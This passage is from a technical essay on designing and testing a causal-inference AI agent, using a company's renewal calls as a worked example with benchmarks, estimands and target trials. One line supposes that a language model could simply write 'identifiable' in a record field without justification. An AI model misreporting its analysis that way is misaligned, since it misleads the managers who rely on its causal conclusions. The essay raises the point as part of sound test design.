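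Yang and colleagues tested only whether OrcheCause finds the right graph. On a dataset about proteins in cells, the discovery algorithm's default settings produced a graph with 21 missing, extra or reversed arrows. Tuning the algorithm and adding knowledge from the paper that introduced the dataset cut this to 14, and adding knowledge from an outside database cut it to 10. The final graph still lacked 42% of the true arrows, and the dataset's paper may have revealed part of the correct graph.

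*Causal AI Scientist*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that CAIS had the best average performance across model families on the CauSciBench benchmark, although some leading models did better with other prompts. *CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, describes more than 300 questions from published studies, textbooks and simulations. On the published studies, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, identified the outcome 95% of the time and the treatment 83% of the time, but the adjustment variables only 52% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the low score on adjustment variables is another reason to have staff approve the graph.

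A sample question in CauSciBench is "What is the effect of education on earnings?" The answer key uses an instrument, whether there was a four-year college in the person's county. Without further assumptions, an instrument gives the effect only for people whose education it changed, and the question isn't explicitly about them. An agent that abstained because it took the question to be about everyone would lose marks here, although the same caution would earn marks on *CausalDS*. The company can avoid this problem in its own tests by stating the estimand.

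### Recording the rung and the evidence

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes that an agent write a structured record before storing or acting on a conclusion. For a causal claim, the record includes the rung, the relevant part of the graph, the assumptions, whether the effect is identifiable, any bounds and the missing evidence. It ends with a verdict to accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject the claim. "Defer" is a useful form of abstention because the agent should also name the evidence that would help most.

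Their main example is the argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores, because students who take music lessons score higher. They provisionally accept the association, defer judgment on the claimed effect, and reject the recommendation as it stands. "Customers who got a call renewed more often, so we should hire more callers" has the same three parts. The recommendation to hire also depends on what callers cost and what else the company could do with the money, which no rung of the causal hierarchy covers.

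Some designers have several agents debate a claim, hoping for a better answer. Chang and Chang argue that if all the evidence is observational, debate about a higher-rung claim can't justify an answer tighter than the bounds that the evidence and stated assumptions allow. Every value within the tightest bounds comes from some model that fits both the evidence and the assumptions, and agreement among agents doesn't rule out any of those models.

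From its records of calls and renewals alone, the company could conclude only that the effect of phoning everyone rather than no one lies between −30 and +70 percentage points. Even if ten agents agreed on +10, the true value could be −15. Debate could help if one agent remembered that another table records usage, or pointed out that staff use it to decide whom to phone. The range would then narrow because of the new data and assumption, and the record should list both.

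Chang and Chang present a design and report no performance results. They acknowledge that automatic checks can confirm that a record is consistent but not that it is true. A language model could simply write "identifiable" in the relevant field. It would be safer to have a program such as the ID algorithm fill in that field, using the graph the call team approved.

### Five questions about the renewal calls

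Suppose the company has records of usage, calls and renewals for the 10,000 customers who were due to renew last year. It has never run an experiment. The head of the call team has approved a graph in which the decision to call a customer depends only on usage and chance. A customer counts as renewed if she pays for another year within 14 days of her renewal date.

| Question | Rung | Decision | Estimand |
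|---|---|---|---|
| Did customers who got a call renew more often? | 1 | How many renewals to forecast from a call list | Renewal rate of customers who got a call minus the rate of those who didn't |
| Would we lose renewals if we stopped the calls? | 2 | Whether to keep the call team | Renewal rate with last year's calls minus the rate if staff had phoned no one |
| Would text messages work as well? | 2 | Whether to replace the calls | For customers on the call list, renewal rate if all got a text minus the rate if all got a call |
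| How many renewals did the calls save? | 3 | How large a bonus to pay the call team | Number of the 2,150 customers who got a call and renewed who would have left without it |
| Did Ben's call lose us this customer? | 3 | Whether to discipline Ben, who made the call | Whether she would have renewed without the call |

The next table gives the answers the agent may report.

| Question | Evidence needed | Identifiable? | Permitted answer |
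|---|---|---|---|
| Call gap | Calls and renewals | Yes | Estimate: 42 points, with no causal wording |
| Stopping the calls | Usage, calls, renewals and the approved graph, or an experiment | Yes | Estimate: 4.2 points; without usage or an experiment, bounds of −7.5 to +21.5 points |
| Text messages | An experiment | Not from the records | Proposed experiment |
| Renewals saved | Usage, calls, renewals and the approved graph | No | Bounds: 641 to 654, widened for sampling error |
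| Ben's call | None that the company could collect | No | Abstention |

**Stopping the calls.** Last year 4,420 customers renewed. After adjusting for usage, the agent estimates that 4,000 would have renewed if staff had phoned no one, a difference of 420 renewals, or 4.2 percentage points. The agent must also report the 95% interval, which is about 3 to 5.5 points. The interval is this wide mainly because only about 240 heavy users got no call, and the agent has to use their renewals to estimate what the other heavy users would have done without one.

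The agent must also report how wrong the graph would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Here, the conclusion would reverse only if the customers staff phoned would, without a call, have renewed at a rate more than 14.5 points higher than unphoned customers with the same usage. The head of the call team can judge whether that is plausible. Using the estimate for next year also assumes that the customers and the way staff choose whom to call stay much the same.

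The bounds apply if the database lacks usage. Stopping the calls could then have cost 2,150 renewals or gained 750.

No customer of this company has ever received a text about renewing, so adjusting the existing data cannot show how texts compare with calls. The agent must not present results from other companies' text campaigns as an estimate for this company. It should propose tossing a coin for each customer on the call list to decide between a text and a call. With about 1,200 customers in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in renewal rates. Last year's list of 2,900 would have been long enough for that, but not for a 2-point difference, which takes about 7,500 customers in each group.

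A person should check the design before anyone sends a message. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), agents had a budget for observations and experiments to find the direct causes of an outcome. With a larger budget and better tools, they tested more candidates, but they still didn't hold the other candidates fixed while testing one. An agent might similarly propose sending the texts a week earlier than the calls, or including a discount. If it did, the company couldn't tell which change made the difference.

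**Renewals saved.** The range of 641 to 654 is narrow because it leaves out sampling error. Including the uncertainty about heavy users who did not get a call widens it to roughly 520 to 780. The agent must report the wider range, and the manager can decide which end to use for the bonus.

**Ben's call.** The company should not let the agent answer this question. With the usage records and the graph, the agent could work out that about 30% of customers who got a call and left would have renewed without the call, but it could not tell whether this customer was one of them.

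A definite answer could still be a poor reason to discipline Ben. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of someone who is offered $10,000 to predict a coin flip correctly, guesses heads and loses. Tails would have won the money, but heads was just as good a guess. Similarly, a call can lose a customer even if making it was sensible. The agent may instead offer the average effect for customers with similar usage. Calls lower the renewal rate of light users by 29 points, which is a good reason to stop phoning them but little evidence of how well Ben handled the call.

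The bar exists because of the decision about Ben. The fact that the question is on rung 3 would not justify it alone, because the number of renewals saved is also on rung 3, and the agent may give bounds for that number.

### Tests for the five answers

The company can generate test tables from the renewal model's equations, so it knows every correct answer. A separate reference program calculates which conclusions each table can support. The questions should use a manager's own words, as in written tests.

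| Question | Test data | The agent passes only if |
|---|---|---|
| Call gap | Calls and renewals | Both rates match the reference query to within 0.1 points, and the answer doesn't credit the calls with the gap |
| Stopping the calls | Three versions: with usage and an approved graph, without either, and with an experiment but no usage | It gives a correct estimate and interval for the first and third versions and correct bounds for the second |
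| Text messages | No texts in the records | It gives no figure for the effect and proposes random assignment in which only the type of message differs |
| Renewals saved | The same three versions | Its range matches the reference program's for each version, and it gives no single figure |
| Ben's call | A customer who left after Ben phoned her | It declines to answer yes or no, even after the manager insists, and offers the average effect |

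An agent that declined to answer any causal question would fail the test about stopping the calls. An agent that reported exactly 645 saved renewals would also fail, even though that is the true number in the model, because the data it received isn't enough to determine a single figure.

The company should run every test many times, because *CausalDS* found that the same agent can give very different estimates on the same task. If an agent passes all 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. About 60 passes in a row would lower that limit to 5%.

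### Other ways to pin down a question

Both intervention questions in the specification needed much more than a rung. "Do the calls work?" shows why. It has at least four readings on rung 2, if we follow Wu and Wang's convention:

| Comparison | Customers | Effect on the renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phone everyone rather than no one | All | −15.0 points |
| Phone everyone rather than keep the current practice | All | −19.2 points |
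| Keep the current practice rather than phone no one | All | +4.2 points |
| Phone rather than don't phone | Those staff chose to phone | +14.5 points |

A manager who saw only one of these figures could reasonably expand the calls or cancel them. Medical researchers have faced the same problem and developed forms that make people choose a comparison before a method.

One such form, the estimand, comes from drug trials. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) is the American edition of an international guideline that also applies to observational studies. An estimand has to specify the treatments, the population, the outcome for each patient and the summary that compares the groups. It also has to cover "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment starts and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*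 (Drury, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a diabetes trial in which more patients on the placebo than on the drug needed extra medication, so comparing the two groups at the end didn't show the effect of the drug alone.

For the renewal calls, a discount that some customers request after a call would be an intercurrent event. The company could count these customers' renewals like any others, which suits deciding whether to keep the call team, or it could ask what the calls would achieve without discounts. The FDA warns that such wording can be ambiguous. "If the customer gets no discount" might mean that the company stops offering discounts or that the customer doesn't ask for one.

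The rung is still useful because the form can describe an estimand that an experiment can't measure without further assumptions. One of the guideline's five strategies for intercurrent events defines the population by what would happen under the treatments. For example, a company might ask about the effect of calls on customers who would request a discount whether or not staff phoned them. Membership in this group depends on what the same customer would do in both situations, so the question is on rung 3. Drury and colleagues recommend using the guideline with causal inference tools such as causal graphs, which make the assumptions explicit.

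The form also takes some skill to fill in. The guideline dates from 2019, and *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, December 2025) still listed topics that needed clarification.

In target trial emulation, which Hernán and James Robins developed for observational data, the analyst first describes the randomised trial that would answer the question. She writes down who could join, what each group would do, when follow-up would start and end, and how to compare the groups. She then imitates that trial as closely as possible using the records.

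The starting date for follow-up can make an ineffective action look effective. Suppose 1,000 customers are a month from their renewal date, and 200 cancel in the first two weeks. Staff then phone 400 of the remaining 800 at random. The calls have no effect, and 300 customers renew in each group. In the database, the renewal rate is 75% for customers who got a call (300 of 400) and 50% for those who didn't (300 of 600), because the second group includes the 200 who had already cancelled. An agent could correctly label the question as rung 2 and still report this 25-point difference as the effect of the calls. In the target trial, follow-up would start for everyone on the day staff decided whom to phone, so the 200 early cancellations would be excluded.

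Target trials are less useful for finding the number of renewals saved, because no trial can measure it. An analyst who looked for such a trial might give up on the question or answer a different one. If she knows the question is on the third rung of Pearl's hierarchy, she can look for bounds on the number instead.

Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, offer a simpler scheme of three tasks: description, prediction and causal inference. It separates reporting last year's renewal rate from forecasting next year's, which Pearl puts together on rung 1. This distinction is useful for an agent because a query can report last year's rate, while a forecast needs a model and a test on new data. But causal inference includes both what would happen if the calls stopped and how many renewals they saved, and an experiment would settle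 only the first question.

| Scheme | Population | Contrast | Period | Can an experiment settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl's rungs | Not fixed | Only partly fixed | Not fixed | Usually clear from the rung |
| Drug-trial estimands | Fixed | Fixed, including events after treatment | Part of the outcome's definition | Depends on the strategy for intercurrent events |
| Target trial emulation | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, with a start and an end | Yes, if someone could run the trial |
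| Description, prediction and causal inference | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not clear from the task |

None of these schemes has a separate entry for the stakes, so the specification lists a decision beside each estimand. The company could use the finding that about 30% of customers who left after a call would have renewed without it to decide whom to phone, but shouldn't record that finding in Ben's personnel file.
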